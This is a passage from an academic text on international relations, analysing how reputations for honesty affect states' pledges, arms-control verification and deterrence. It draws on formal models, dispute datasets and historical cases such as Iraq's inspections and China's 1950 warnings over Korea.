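*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person deciding whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. Even someone with bad motives benefits from being reliable for a while, because people will rely on a trusted adviser when something important comes up. In the model, an enemy tells the truth while the stakes are low, then lies once when they are high enough to be worth the loss of credibility.

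Take a state for which being believed is worth R = 0.11, as in the example of Sartori's model where war reduces each side's payoff by 0.4, and suppose that others would certainly catch it if it broke a pledge. If it cares only about its own gain, it will keep every pledge that it would gain 0.05 by breaking, and will break the first one that it would gain 0.2 by breaking. An observer who thinks the state is equally likely to be sincere or merely calculating will still think so after ten kept pledges of the smaller kind, because either type would have kept them. A long record of honoured agreements on fishing quotas or missile-test notifications is therefore weak evidence about a pledge to give up a decisive weapon.

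Starting with small agreements and moving on to larger ones is often sensible, because an early betrayal does less harm. But small agreements screen out only the states that would cheat for small gains. A state willing to wait for a larger gain will keep the small agreements, and its record of keeping them makes the later betrayal more damaging.

### How likely discovery has to be

The value of R can also be compared with the gain from a secret breach. The next few calculations are illustrations that use R = 0.11 and a discount factor of δ = 0.9 from Sartori's model of threats. Nobody has measured either number for a pledge of restraint. R would probably be smaller where breaches are hard to see, because listeners would give less weight to a state's words to begin with.

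Suppose that breaking a pledge in secret gains a state g in each period, and that in each period other states discover the breach with probability d. A state that cheats for one period gains g and loses d × R on average. It keeps the pledge if

g ≤ d × R.

Cheating for longer does not change the condition, because the state faces the same comparison every period until somebody catches it. With g = 0.03, the state does better by staying honest if d is at least 0.03/0.11, or 27 percent per period. If the breach gained only 0.01, a 9 percent chance would be enough, and if it gained more than 0.11, even certain discovery would not deter it. In the equilibrium where states believe every threat, R is 0.55, so a 5.5 percent chance of discovery would deter a breach that gains 0.03. States that already expect honesty from each other can therefore rely on much weaker monitoring.

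Here d is the chance that the states whose trust matters become convinced of the breach. An intelligence service may know about a violation but fail to persuade anyone. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, describes the "Yellow Rain" affair, in which the Reagan administration accused Moscow and its allies of chemical and biological attacks in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The administration failed to win support for the charge, and many American allies concluded that they could not trust the United States to keep the evidence straight. Roberts adds that some governments find it more convenient to argue about American evidence than to act on it.

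Monitors also make mistakes in the other direction. If other states wrongly accuse an honest state with probability f in each period, and believe the accusation, then a state that keeps its pledge still loses f × R on average. Breaking the pledge adds only the difference, so honesty pays if

g ≤ (d − f) × R.

With d = 0.30 and f = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.0275, so a pledge fails if breaking it is worth 0.03, though it would have held without false accusations. An inspectorate that lowers its standard of proof might raise d to 0.50 and f to 0.30. It would catch many more cheats but deter fewer, because the gap between d and f would shrink from 0.25 to 0.20. If accusers are as likely to blame the innocent as the guilty, reputation gives no reason to keep the pledge.

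### How soon discovery has to come

Sometimes the truth is almost certain to come out eventually, because a scientist defects or a successor government opens the files. Suppose that discovery is certain but comes k periods after the breach begins. The state collects g in each of those k periods, which is worth

g(1 + δ + … + δ^(k−1)) = g(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ)

today. It then loses R, but only k periods from now, so the loss is worth δ^k × R today. The pledge holds if

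g(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) ≤ δ^k × R.

With R = 0.11, δ = 0.9 and g = 0.03, the numbers are as follows.

| Periods before discovery | Gain from cheating, valued today | Loss of reputation, valued today | Does the pledge hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.099 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.057 | 0.089 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.080 | No, by a hair |
| 5 | 0.123 | 0.065 | No |
| 10 | 0.195 | 0.038 | No |

Delay weakens the incentive to keep a pledge in two ways, because the state collects the gains from cheating for longer and discounts the later penalty more heavily. The first effect matters more in this example. Even a state that did not discount the future would start cheating if discovery took four periods, since it would gain 0.03 per period, or 0.12 in total, and lose only 0.11. With a delay of ten periods and δ = 0.9, the pledge holds only if cheating gains less than 0.006 per period, about a twentieth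 of R.

The calculation treats the state as a single actor that will still be there when the cheating is discovered. Suppose instead that a leader makes the decision, and she has a 30 percent chance of losing office in each period and does not care what happens afterwards. Her effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Two periods of cheating are then worth 0.049 to her, more than the reputational loss of 0.044, so she breaks a pledge that a permanent state would have kept. Guisinger and Smith's mechanism, in which citizens remove a leader to restore their country's credibility, also has no effect on her if she has already left office.

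A period in Sartori's game is the time between one dispute and the next, and its length in years is an open question. If important disputes come every two years, a three-period delay in discovery is six years, and secret programmes can stay hidden that long. Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years after the Gulf War, until a family quarrel led Saddam Hussein's son-in-law to defect.

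### When the breach wins a lasting advantage

The conditions so far assume that a state stops gaining from a breach once others discover it. That is a fair assumption when a state secretly overfishes or underreports its emissions, but it fits badly when a state cheats to acquire something it will keep afterwards, such as a working nuclear weapon.

Suppose a completed breach gives the state a permanent advantage worth b per period. At δ = 0.9, this is worth 10b at the moment of completion. Even if the others discover the breach that same day, the state loses only R, so the pledge holds only if 10b ≤ R, which means b can be at most 0.011. An advantage of 0.03 per period is worth 0.30 in total, nearly three times R. In the table above, a breach that gained the same 0.03 per period was not worth starting if the others would discover it after two periods. If the gain is permanent, prompt discovery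 after the weapon is finished does not help.

The reputation may also be worth less to the state once it has the weapon, because a state that can get its way by force has less need to persuade. Sartori's model gives some support for this. When each side's loss from fighting is 0.1 instead of 0.4, R falls from 0.11 to less than 0.03. If a new weapon reduced its owner's loss that much, and R fell to 0.03, the largest lasting advantage that a reputation could outweigh would be 0.003. The comparison is loose, because in her game the loss falls for both sides at once.

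However, acquiring the weapon may raise the value of being believed. A powerful state still wants others to believe its assurances, because a rival that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to give way. A nuclear threat also has to be credible to be useful. But R would have to be about 0.30 to outweigh an advantage of 0.03 per period, and the state would have to expect the others to keep distrusting it for long enough to cause that much harm.

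If breaking the pledge brings a lasting advantage, a reputation for honesty protects the pledge mainly when others are likely to discover the programme before it succeeds. Their response to the discovery matters as much as its effect on their beliefs about the pledger's honesty.

### After detection

In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the RAND Corporation, the American strategist Fred Iklé (1960) argued that governments were putting too much faith in detection. He wrote that the risk of detection will probably not deter a potential violator unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He made the argument famous the following year in a *Foreign Affairs* article entitled "After Detection—What?", when the main proposal under discussion was a ban on nuclear tests. He wrote there that a government planning to cheat also plans how to discourage, circumvent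 or absorb the reaction.

Iklé expected little from world opinion as a response to violations, writing that "one reason world opinion is so impotent is that memory is so short." In Sartori's model, a bluffer's punishment lasts two periods, and a shorter one would make R too small to support honest threats. Iklé suspected that observers forget too quickly to sustain honest diplomacy. He also expected little from economic and political sanctions. He thought they would impress cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and that the injured country might drop them to protect other policies that seemed more promising than punishing a breach it could not undo.

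He divided military responses into two kinds. A restorative response puts the military balance back where it would have been without the agreement. The trouble is that a violator who expects only this has nothing to lose, a position Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even." If the breach is worth G when nobody notices and nothing when somebody does, cheating gains (1 − d) × G on average and never leaves the violator worse off. A punitive response goes further, with new military spending and an end to negotiated restraint, so that the violator ends up in a worse position than if it had complied. To deter the breach, the extra loss P has to satisfy

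d × P ≥ (1 − d) × G.

If others would discover a breach one time in four, the penalty for a discovered breach must be at least three times the gain from an undiscovered one to deter it. The violator's loss of credibility is part of that penalty, but Iklé's scepticism about memory suggests that it will rarely be enough by itself.

A punitive response also strains the country that carries it out. Iklé wrote that those who want to deter violations must show that they would accept a heavier defence burden and risk a faster arms race. This warning has the same credibility problem as any other threat. If a state has often denounced violations and then done nothing, a potential violator can reasonably expect it to do nothing again. A reputation for honesty may therefore matter more for the states that police a pledge than for the state that made it.

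Forty years later, Roberts thought that part of Iklé's pessimism was out of date. The United States had by then joined more than thirty arms control measures, many with standing bodies to handle complaints, and the UN Security Council had taken on a role that Iklé hardly anticipated. But Roberts also noted that when a treaty has many members, a breach may threaten only a few of them, a problem Iklé had not needed to consider because he was writing about two superpowers. Middle Eastern parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed only a limited political interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, and East Asian parties showed little interest in restoring Iraq's.

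This is a mixed finding for a theory based on reputation. A state can learn from a lie without feeling threatened by it, so an East Asian government that did nothing about Iraq may still have trusted Iraqi statements less. But Sartori's R depends on listeners acting differently in later disputes. If most governments that hear about a breach expect no future dealings in which the violator's word would matter, R is close to zero for them, and only the distrust of its neighbours counts.

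### Why a state may refuse to be watched

Most of these conditions would be easy to satisfy if d were close to 1, and states could often raise d by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this makes the scarcity of arms control a puzzle. The world spent about 2.2 percent of its output on its militaries in 2016, and rivals could often have reached the same political outcome with less. Fear of secret cheating doesn't explain why they didn't, since any state that wanted to prove its compliance could open its territory to the other side, and with enough monitoring neither side would need to trust the other.

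In their model, state A watches state B, which can arm. In each period A either takes a costly step, such as an attack or an arms build-up, or offers B a settlement. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to spend an amount C on a weapons programme. The programme succeeds in that period with probability λ, and everyone knows when it has. If it does not succeed, A detects the attempt with probability τ. A deal in which B stays closed to inspectors is possible if

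δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δλW − C,

where S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, and W is how much better off B would be with the new weapon than if A caught and punished it. On the right is the temptation to cheat. On the left is the most that B could lose by cheating, multiplied by the chance that A finds out, whether by catching the programme or by seeing it succeed.

S replaces R in the earlier conditions, and τ replaces d. Here B risks losing only the benefit of this particular deal, not its general credibility. If exposure also made other states doubt B's word elsewhere, R could be added to S and a lower τ would be enough. This added loss would help least against the most dangerous programmes, because a B that expects to succeed quickly will usually be armed by the time it faces criticism.

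The condition explains which arms are easy to limit without inspections. The faster a state could build the weapon, and the more the weapon would change the balance of power, the better the monitoring has to be. A country skilled in nuclear technology therefore needs closer watching than one that is not. Limiting that country to no nuclear weapons also takes closer watching than limiting it to a hundred, since one hidden bomb matters far more in the first case. Capabilities that resemble civilian ones are even harder to limit. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar importance, because warships are easy to recognize as weapons. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree, and states do not want to give up the civilian ones.

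If spies and satellites cannot see enough, B has to let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether B was arming, the two sides would always reach a deal, however strong B's temptation to cheat. Perfect monitoring would leave A no worse off militarily than it would be without an agreement, and both sides would save the cost of the arms race. Their main results also hold when both sides can arm, as they show in an online appendix.

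But inspectors also learn things they did not come to check, such as where B's air defences are and which of its units are short of ammunition. This information would help A in a war, so B has to fear that A will use it to attack. Monitoring must therefore be good enough to reassure A and limited enough to be safe for B, and sometimes no level of monitoring is both.

### What refusal looks like from outside

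One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq between the Gulf War and the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office also protected him. The United States was meanwhile trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

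American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof of guilt. The intelligence community's conclusion in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons rested almost entirely on presumption, since Iraq was known to be good at concealment and a lack of evidence was what one would expect from a hidden programme. Iraq was suffering the penalty for a breach it was not committing at the time. In the notation above, f was nearly as high as d, and Iraq's reputation gave it little reason to go on complying. The model leaves this out by assuming that A never sees a breach that has not happened.

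Refusing inspection is therefore an ambiguous signal, because a state may be hiding a secret programme or protecting other secrets. Observers who cannot tell the difference learn little from the refusal, just as Germany learned little from Russian warnings in 1914.

The Iraqi case is less clear-cut than Coe and Vaynman suggest. They argue that without the threat to the regime, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. But they also report that Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, and a government with that plan would have disliked permanent inspections even if there were no risk of a coup. Other investigators thought that Saddam resisted in order to keep Iran and his domestic enemies guessing. The recordings show that officials worried about the regime's security, and the obstruction, which was concentrated on the palaces and the security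 office, fits that explanation, but this evidence doesn't show that security was the only motive.

Between the world wars the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship, which took years, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Limits on armies and air forces did need them, because civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers and former conscripts could be called up again. France insisted on inspections, and Britain resisted them. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that they would expose the "bareness of the cupboard", since British stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. Inspections would have made a British pledge to limit arms believable. But Britain had also promised under the Locarno Treaty to defend France against Germany, and ministers feared that inspections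 would show France that Britain could not keep that promise.

The superpowers sometimes found ways to detect cheating without exposing too many secrets. Talks on a nuclear freeze failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I negotiations succeeded after satellites let each side see more for itself. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have given Soviet inspectors access to stealth technology and other secrets. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, negotiators limited the most intrusive monitoring to a single missile factory. A sensor there would detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted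 ones. Both sides knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they signed because a moderate chance of detection was enough to deter cheating on a scale that mattered.

The three cases cover arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Coe and Vaynman claim only that the trade-off arose in each of these races and is common enough to explain a substantial part of the failures, not that it caused 40 percent of the spending. They chose the cases for variety rather than from a complete list of attempted agreements, so it is uncertain how often the trade-off is decisive.

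One suggested remedy is a third-party monitor that would inspect everything and report only whether the state was complying. In principle this removes the trade-off, but the inspected state must trust the monitor not to pass on what it sees, which Iraq had reason to doubt, and the other side must trust the monitor's report without seeing the evidence.

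## What dispute data show

Researchers can't directly observe R, the value of a reputation for honesty, so they look for its effects in records of past disputes. If *The Might of the Pen* is right, a state caught bluffing should do worse in its next few disputes than one that told the truth, and the difference should appear in a large enough collection of disputes.

### Sartori's tests

Sartori made this comparison in *Deterrence by Diplomacy*. Some of her tests concern the escalation of disputes. In others, she examines whether a defender's reputation affects earlier decisions by other states to begin a militarized dispute with it, or by anyone to attempt deterrence. She also considers the military balance and checks how robust her results are. She presents the results as evidence that honesty matters.

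Her theory can predict that a reputation for honesty brings a state fewer demands but more wars. In the version of her model where war costs each side 0.4 and the odds are even, a defender in good standing admits about 25 times in 100 disputes that it will not fight, and the challenger then always makes its demand. The defender threatens the other 75 times, and 69 percent of challengers press on. It therefore faces about 77 demands and fights 29 wars, while a defender whose words nobody believes faces 91 demands and fights 18 wars. A researcher who counted demands would conclude that an honest record helps a state, while one who counted wars might conclude that it does harm.

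When war costs each side only 0.1, being believed deters only about 5 more challengers in 100, a difference that a statistical test could easily miss.

It is also hard to decide which states were caught bluffing. Records may show that a government threatened to fight and then gave way, but that doesn't prove the threat was false at the time. A prime minister may intend to carry out a threat and then lose the support of parliament a week later. This problem doesn't arise in Sartori's model, because the defender values the land the same amount throughout a dispute.

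Few statistical studies of military disputes have dealt with honesty as directly as hers. Her MIT publication list includes no later test of this kind, and there seem to be no independent replications, so the finding calls for more caution than one that several teams have reproduced. There is much more research on reputations for resolve.

### What happens to states that give way

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's 2015 article in *International Organization* found that states which give way face about twice as many challenges. They used a standard collection of militarized disputes, which lists 2,332 incidents between 1816 and 2001, from threats and displays of force to open fighting. For each pair of countries in each year, they checked whether one started a dispute with the other. If the potential target had yielded in an earlier dispute without using force, they gave it a bad-reputation score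 of 1 in the year after it yielded, which fell by 0.1 a year until it reached zero.

A country that had yielded the year before was more than two and a half times as likely to face a new dispute as one that had not yielded for ten years. Some of this gap exists because certain countries are involved in more disputes of every kind. When Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo allowed for the number of disputes the target had been in over the previous decade, the ratio fell but stayed above two. They also allowed for the two countries' strength, political systems, alliances and great-power status, and for whether they were neighbours. The result held up when they used a different dataset of crises, and when they compared each pair of countries only with itself in other years, which removes lasting differences between pairs, such as an old grievance.

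Military success had a smaller effect. A country with no military victory in the previous ten years was 50 percent more likely to face a challenge than one that had won the year before.

These ratios apply to rare events, as the collection contains only twelve or thirteen disputes a year worldwide. If a neighbour had a 1 in 200 chance of starting a dispute this year, giving way would raise that to a little over 1 in 100. For a country with many potential challengers, though, the added risk could be substantial.

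Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain objected in *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016) that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo had measured the outcomes of disputes, not what anyone thought of the countries involved. In her view, they showed only that states that are good at winning disputes get into fewer of them. The objection is serious because a country whose army is in disarray might yield and attract challengers for that reason alone, without anyone learning from its past conduct. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's measure of strength combines demographic, economic and military totals, so it would miss this kind of temporary weakness.

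The results on territory are harder to explain by weakness alone. A country that had backed down in a territorial dispute the year before was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge as one that had not done so for ten years. Backing down over other issues had a far smaller effect on territorial challenges that was not statistically significant (p = 0.067). A country that is simply weak should attract challenges of every kind. But a claimant that has gained one district may return for the next because it still wants the land, whatever it thinks of the owner's resolve.

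Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also tested whether outsiders react, by looking only at countries other than the one to which the target had yielded. The increase in the risk of a challenge was about 60 percent, compared with over 100 percent when that country was included. If reputation explains this, third parties learn from disputes they took no part in, but less than the participants do.

### Open concessions and broken threats

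When a state openly gives way in a dispute, Sartori expects its later threats over important issues to be more credible, so that it gets its way more often on the issues it cares about most. The theory of resolve instead predicts that it will face new challenges. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's score cannot show which prediction is right, because it treats open concessions and broken threats alike.

| What the state did | Do others believe its next threat? (Sartori) | What happens to later challenges? (resolve) | Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's score |
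|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted it would not fight, then gave way | Yes | More | Bad |
| Threatened, then gave way without fighting | Not for a time | More | Bad |
| Threatened falsely, and the rival backed off | Yes | Unclear | None |
| Threatened, then fought and won | Yes | Fewer | Good |
| Threatened, then fought and lost | Yes | Unclear | None |

Sartori's model can itself produce an apparent penalty for giving way. With a war cost of 0.4, a defender in good standing gives way in about 48 disputes out of 100, 25 times after admitting that it will not fight and 23 times after a failed bluff. In their next disputes, the honest defenders face demands 77 percent of the time and the exposed bluffers 91 percent. A researcher who grouped them together would find a rate of 84 percent and might conclude that conceding invites challenges. But in the model an honest concession does no harm, and the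 rise from 77 to 84 percent comes entirely from the bluffers.

But a rise from 77 to 84 percent is an increase of only about a tenth, while Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that the risk more than doubled. The comparison is rough because the model starts with two states already in dispute, while the dispute data count how often disputes begin. Still, broken threats alone are unlikely to explain an effect that large.

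The evidence on territory also fits a reputation for resolve better than a reputation for honesty. If other governments catch one bluffing over fishing rights, they learn that it sometimes makes false threats, which should weaken its next threat over territory too. If they learn only that it cares little about fishing rights, they have no reason to expect it to give up territory. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found only a weak link between yielding on other issues and later territorial challenges. Honesty could still have an effect, because their test measures how often others start disputes, not whether they believe threats once a dispute is under way.

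Researchers could separate the two explanations further with the same data, which rate each country's most hostile act in a dispute. Some countries that yielded without using force took no military action, while others threatened or displayed force before yielding. If honesty is what matters, only the countries that threatened or displayed force should have more trouble deterring rivals afterwards. If resolve is what matters, both groups should. Even this test would miss false threats made in private, as well as concessions made before anyone threatened force, which never enter the data.

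In their score for victory, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo gave a good reputation to countries that used force and achieved their full aims, as the Soviet Union did when it crushed the Prague Spring in 1968. This score does not measure honesty, because a government that promised its neighbour peace and then conquered it would get the top mark.

They found no statistically distinguishable difference in the risk of a challenge between countries where the leader who had backed down was still in office and countries where that leader had gone. This goes against the idea that a new leader gives a country a fresh start. Renshon and colleagues' survey respondents did give some extra weight to having the same leader. Both results concern resolve, though, and may not carry over to honesty.

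### Bluffs that nobody called

Dispute data do not reveal successful bluffs. In Sartori's example, about 23 of the 75 threats made in 100 disputes persuade the challenger to stay away. Of these 23, 10 are false, but a researcher would see all 23 as successful warnings.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the study. A researcher testing whether a reputation for honesty benefits a state should count a successful bluffer as honest, because other governments think it is. If an archive shows fifty years later that the threat was empty, the researcher should still count the state as honest for the years in between, because other governments did not know at the time.

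To find out how often governments lie, a researcher would need to count successful bluffs as well as exposed ones. In Sartori's model, the threats that challengers test would be a fair sample, because a challenger cannot tell a false threat from a sincere one. Bluffs make up 44 percent of both tested and untested threats in the model. Real challengers have spies and experience, and presumably test the threats they doubt. The threats that end in a visible retreat or a war would then include too many bluffs, making governments look less honest than they are. With restraint pledges, governments would look more honest than they are, because successful lies go uncounted.

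### Who gets into a crisis in the first place

States choose which disputes to enter, and this distorts any comparison of those disputes. In *Deterrence*, Lebow and Stein examined two prominent studies of attempts to protect a third country from a specific threat of attack. They argued that successes are hard to identify because a country that never planned to attack looks the same as one that gave up its plan after a warning, so researchers must infer what it intended.

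Lebow and Stein took a dataset by Paul Huth and Bruce Russett and removed many cases in which the threats were not very credible. Deterrence failed more often in the cases that remained. In *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, Fearon (2002) pointed out that we should expect this result if states act strategically, even though it seems to count against the theory that credible threats deter.

Suppose 100 governments want the territory of a country known for meaning what it says. Eighty give up without trying. The other 20 want the land badly enough to start a crisis, and only 2 of them back down when warned. Suppose 100 governments also want the territory of a less trusted country. Thirty give up without trying, 70 start a crisis, and 21 of those back down when warned. In these crises, the trusted country's warnings work 10 percent of the time and the other country's work 30 percent of the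 time. Yet only 18 governments press on against the trusted country, compared with 49 against the other, because its reputation deterred most of them before a crisis began.

The record of American threats may reflect the same effect. According to Pfundstein Chamberlain, between 1945 and 2007 the United States carried out every threat it made in a crisis to force another state to change its behaviour. Yet since the end of the Cold War, such threats have failed more often than they have worked. If some governments gave in early because they believed the United States, those that held out until there was a crisis would be unusually stubborn. The failures may therefore not mean that its record of keeping its word did little good.

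Pfundstein Chamberlain argues instead that weak states believe the United States will begin a war but doubt that it will make large sacrifices to win one. In her account, Saddam Hussein expected an American attack in 2003 and resisted anyway. This limits what honesty can achieve, because a target may believe a threat and still prefer war to giving in. Sartori's model allows for this too. In its example with costly wars, a fifth of challengers go ahead even when every threat is true.

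The usual statistical remedy for selection is to estimate together whether a dispute begins and how it develops. This works best with a factor that affects whether a dispute begins but has no separate effect on how it develops. Such factors are rare in international politics, since whatever makes a state more willing to start a dispute usually also makes it more willing to fight. Sartori published a method in 2003 that does not require one. Any method of this kind still depends on assumptions about unmeasured influences.

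Backing down may also change how a state itself behaves. In *Multiple audiences and reputation building in international conflicts* (2010), Clare and Danilovic studied strategic rivalries from 1816 to 1999 and found support for the argument that a state with several rivals and a record of past failures has reason to start and escalate conflicts to look resolute again. A country that has just backed down may therefore soon be in another dispute because it started one. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo partly guarded against this by counting only disputes that the other side began, but a government eager to look tough can also provoke a rival into making the first military move.

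### Do firm words go with success?

All these studies infer reputation from what states did. Roseanne McManus's *Fighting words* (2014) instead measures how strongly American presidents expressed resolve during militarized disputes, using content analysis, which classifies statements by fixed rules and counts them. The more resolved their statements were, the more likely the United States was to prevail, and she describes the effect as substantial and robust.

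This is evidence that public statements correlate with outcomes. It is weaker evidence that the statements caused the success, because a president may speak more firmly when he cares more about the dispute or expects to win it. It also doesn't show that honesty was responsible, because McManus measured how firm a statement was, not whether the president meant it or whether his predecessors had kept their word. If the statements did help, it may be because adversaries expected American voters to punish a president who retreated. These audience costs would explain the result without any reputation abroad. The study also covers only one country, which was often much stronger than its opponents.

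### Kept and broken alliances

An alliance treaty resembles a restraint pledge more closely than a threat does. In both, a government promises now what it will do in circumstances that may not arise for years, leaving its successors to decide whether to honour the promise. Alliance data also avoid some of the problems of crisis data. Gibler's *The Costs of Reneging* (2008) studies alliances because selection problems had hampered earlier statistical tests of reputation, and studies of individual crises had found little support for reputation effects.

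He examined which pairs of states formed alliances, and found that leaders who had violated earlier agreements were less likely to form new ones while they remained in office. *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation*, by Crescenzi and colleagues (2012), measured each state's alliance history from treaties between 1816 and 2000, and found that a record of keeping agreements made later alliances more likely. Neither result proves that governments were judging honesty. A state that abandoned an ally may also have been weak, isolated or reluctant to sign anything else, any of which would reduce its later alliances.

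Some broken promises seem to do no lasting damage. *Previous commitments & future promises* studies 60 states whose alliances had ended before 1950, looking for combinations of yes-or-no conditions that accompany an outcome. States that had violated an alliance because of constraints beyond their control could still find allies afterwards. An ally that sends no troops because it is being invaded has broken its promise, but other governments learn little about whether it would keep the next one.

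LeVeck and Narang (2017), in *How International Reputation Matters*, develop this into a general rule. In their theory, a past violation is informative only if it separates reliable states from unreliable ones. A breach is strong evidence that a state is unreliable if most others would have kept the treaty in those circumstances, and no evidence if all would have broken it. Governments looking at an abandoned ally can usually judge what other states would have done better than the customers in Fudenberg and colleagues' model can, because the war that tested the alliance is public.

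*International reputation and alliance portfolios* notes that earlier studies, including those by Gibler and by Crescenzi and colleagues, agree that states keep forming alliances with partners known to be unreliable, even though uncertainty about an alliance could make deterrence fail. In Sartori's model, by contrast, other states completely ignore what an exposed bluffer says for two periods. If real governments only become somewhat warier, R is smaller than the model implies.

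Gibler found a penalty for breaking an alliance agreement while the leader who broke it was in office. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, by contrast, found that challenges continued after an irresolute leader had left. These findings are compatible, since Gibler's result does not show that a successor starts with a clean record. But if a reputation for breaking promises attaches to leaders more than a reputation for backing down does, a government could regain trust in its pledges by changing leaders, even though it could not repair its reputation for resolve that way.

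Other governments can see when a state fails to join its ally's war. The alliance studies therefore provide evidence about how much a state loses once others know it broke its word, but not about how likely others are to discover a secret breach.

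## What archives show about whether past words are remembered

Dispute data don't show what anyone thought of a state that backed down. If Sartori is right, some officials who received a warning should have recorded whether the sender's earlier warnings had proved true. The most detailed historical case in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* is the American decision to disregard China's warnings in the autumn of 1950.

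### China's warnings over Korea

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950 and nearly conquered it. On 15 September General Douglas MacArthur, the United Nations commander, landed troops behind the invaders at Inchon, and their army collapsed. The American government then had to choose between stopping at the 38th parallel, the prewar dividing line, and taking the North, which borders China.

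Chinese leaders tried to deter an advance. On 25 September the acting chief of staff, Nie Rongzhen, told the Indian ambassador in Beijing, K. M. Panikkar, that China would not sit with folded hands while the Americans came up to its border. Five days later Premier Zhou Enlai gave a similar warning in a public speech. Shortly after midnight on 3 October Zhou summoned Panikkar and told him that China would enter the war if American troops crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. The United States had no diplomats in Beijing, so India passed the message on. American troops began crossing on 7 October. Chinese troops entered Korea on 19 October, and in late November they drove the UN army back into the South.

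The warning could have changed the American decision. MacArthur's instructions of 27 September allowed him to operate in the North only if neither China nor the Soviet Union had entered it, announced that it would, or threatened to oppose him there. Zhou's message was such a threat. Washington went ahead because senior officials did not think he meant it.

American officials gave several reasons for doubting China's warning. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, told a British official on 4 October that it was probably a bluff. He said the Chinese risked nothing by speaking privately to the Indian ambassador, Panikkar, since they could disown the conversation, and that if they wanted to join the poker game they would have to put more on the table. In September he had said on television that it would be "sheer madness" for China to intervene. President Truman wrote in his memoirs that Panikkar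 had often played the Chinese communists' game, and that the message looked like an attempt to blackmail the UN, which was about to vote on Korea. On 15 October, MacArthur told Truman on Wake Island that there was very little chance of Chinese intervention. He thought China could get no more than 50,000 or 60,000 soldiers across the Yalu River, with no air force to protect them.

Sartori traces the disbelief to China's earlier threats over Taiwan. After winning the civil war on the mainland in 1949, the Chinese communists announced that in 1950 they would take the island, where the defeated Nationalists had fled. On 27 June Truman ordered the American Seventh Fleet into the strait. Zhou denounced this the next day and vowed that China would liberate Taiwan whatever the Americans did, but no invasion followed. In Sartori's reading, China had lost its credibility through these unfulfilled threats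 by the time it made one that it carried out.

The sequence of events fits her theory well, but it is harder to show that Americans made the connection. None of the three men mentions Taiwan in these explanations. Acheson's poker remark concerns how little China risked by sending the message, which is closer to Fearon's argument than to Sartori's. The threats over Taiwan were also poor evidence of dishonesty. China had been preparing an invasion when the fleet arrived, and almost any country without a proper navy would have called it off. Under LeVeck and Narang's rule, a broken promise is informative only if other states would have kept it, so Americans should have learned little from the episode. Observers in Sartori's game don't allow for such circumstances, so the case supports her theory only if American officials didn't either.

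### Other reasons for disbelief

Truman's complaint about Panikkar suggests that China chose the wrong messenger. This can be only part of the explanation, because Zhou's public speech did not go through Panikkar, and Truman recorded that similar reports had come from several other capitals. But the clearest reasoning about a reputation for honesty in Truman's account concerns the Indian ambassador, not China, since Truman judged the message by the past conduct of the man who carried it.

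Zhou's most explicit warning also came late, six days after MacArthur received his orders, when South Korean troops had already crossed the parallel and victory seemed close. Officials who had committed to an advance had strong reason to hope that the warning was false. A warning in August would have been easier to heed, but Chinese leaders may not have known then what they would need to prevent.

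The psychologist Irving Janis, in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), attributed the decision to groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to protect its agreement by ignoring doubts. Truman's advisers did share a low opinion of the Chinese government, and in November they were slow to challenge MacArthur. Before the crossing, however, some State Department specialists on Asia told their superiors that it was not safe to dismiss the warning as a bluff. Senior officials considered these doubts and overruled them, so groupthink explains the October decision to cross less well than it explains the failure to challenge MacArthur sooner in November.

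Low estimates of China's strength explain the disbelief better than distrust of its words does, because the disbelief lasted after Chinese soldiers had appeared. In late October they attacked South Korean units, and at the start of November they badly mauled an American regiment at Unsan before withdrawing. On 24 November MacArthur still launched what he expected to be his final offensive. Distrust of China's words cannot explain his confidence by then, because his forces had already fought the Chinese army and he still misjudged its size and purpose.

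A defender of Sartori could reply that a warning is useful precisely when a rival underestimates the sender. The low estimates explain what the Americans believed before Zhou spoke, and his lack of credibility would explain why he failed to change their minds. Both accounts can be true, but if officials thought intervention would be a disaster for China, even a sender with a clean record might have failed to persuade them.

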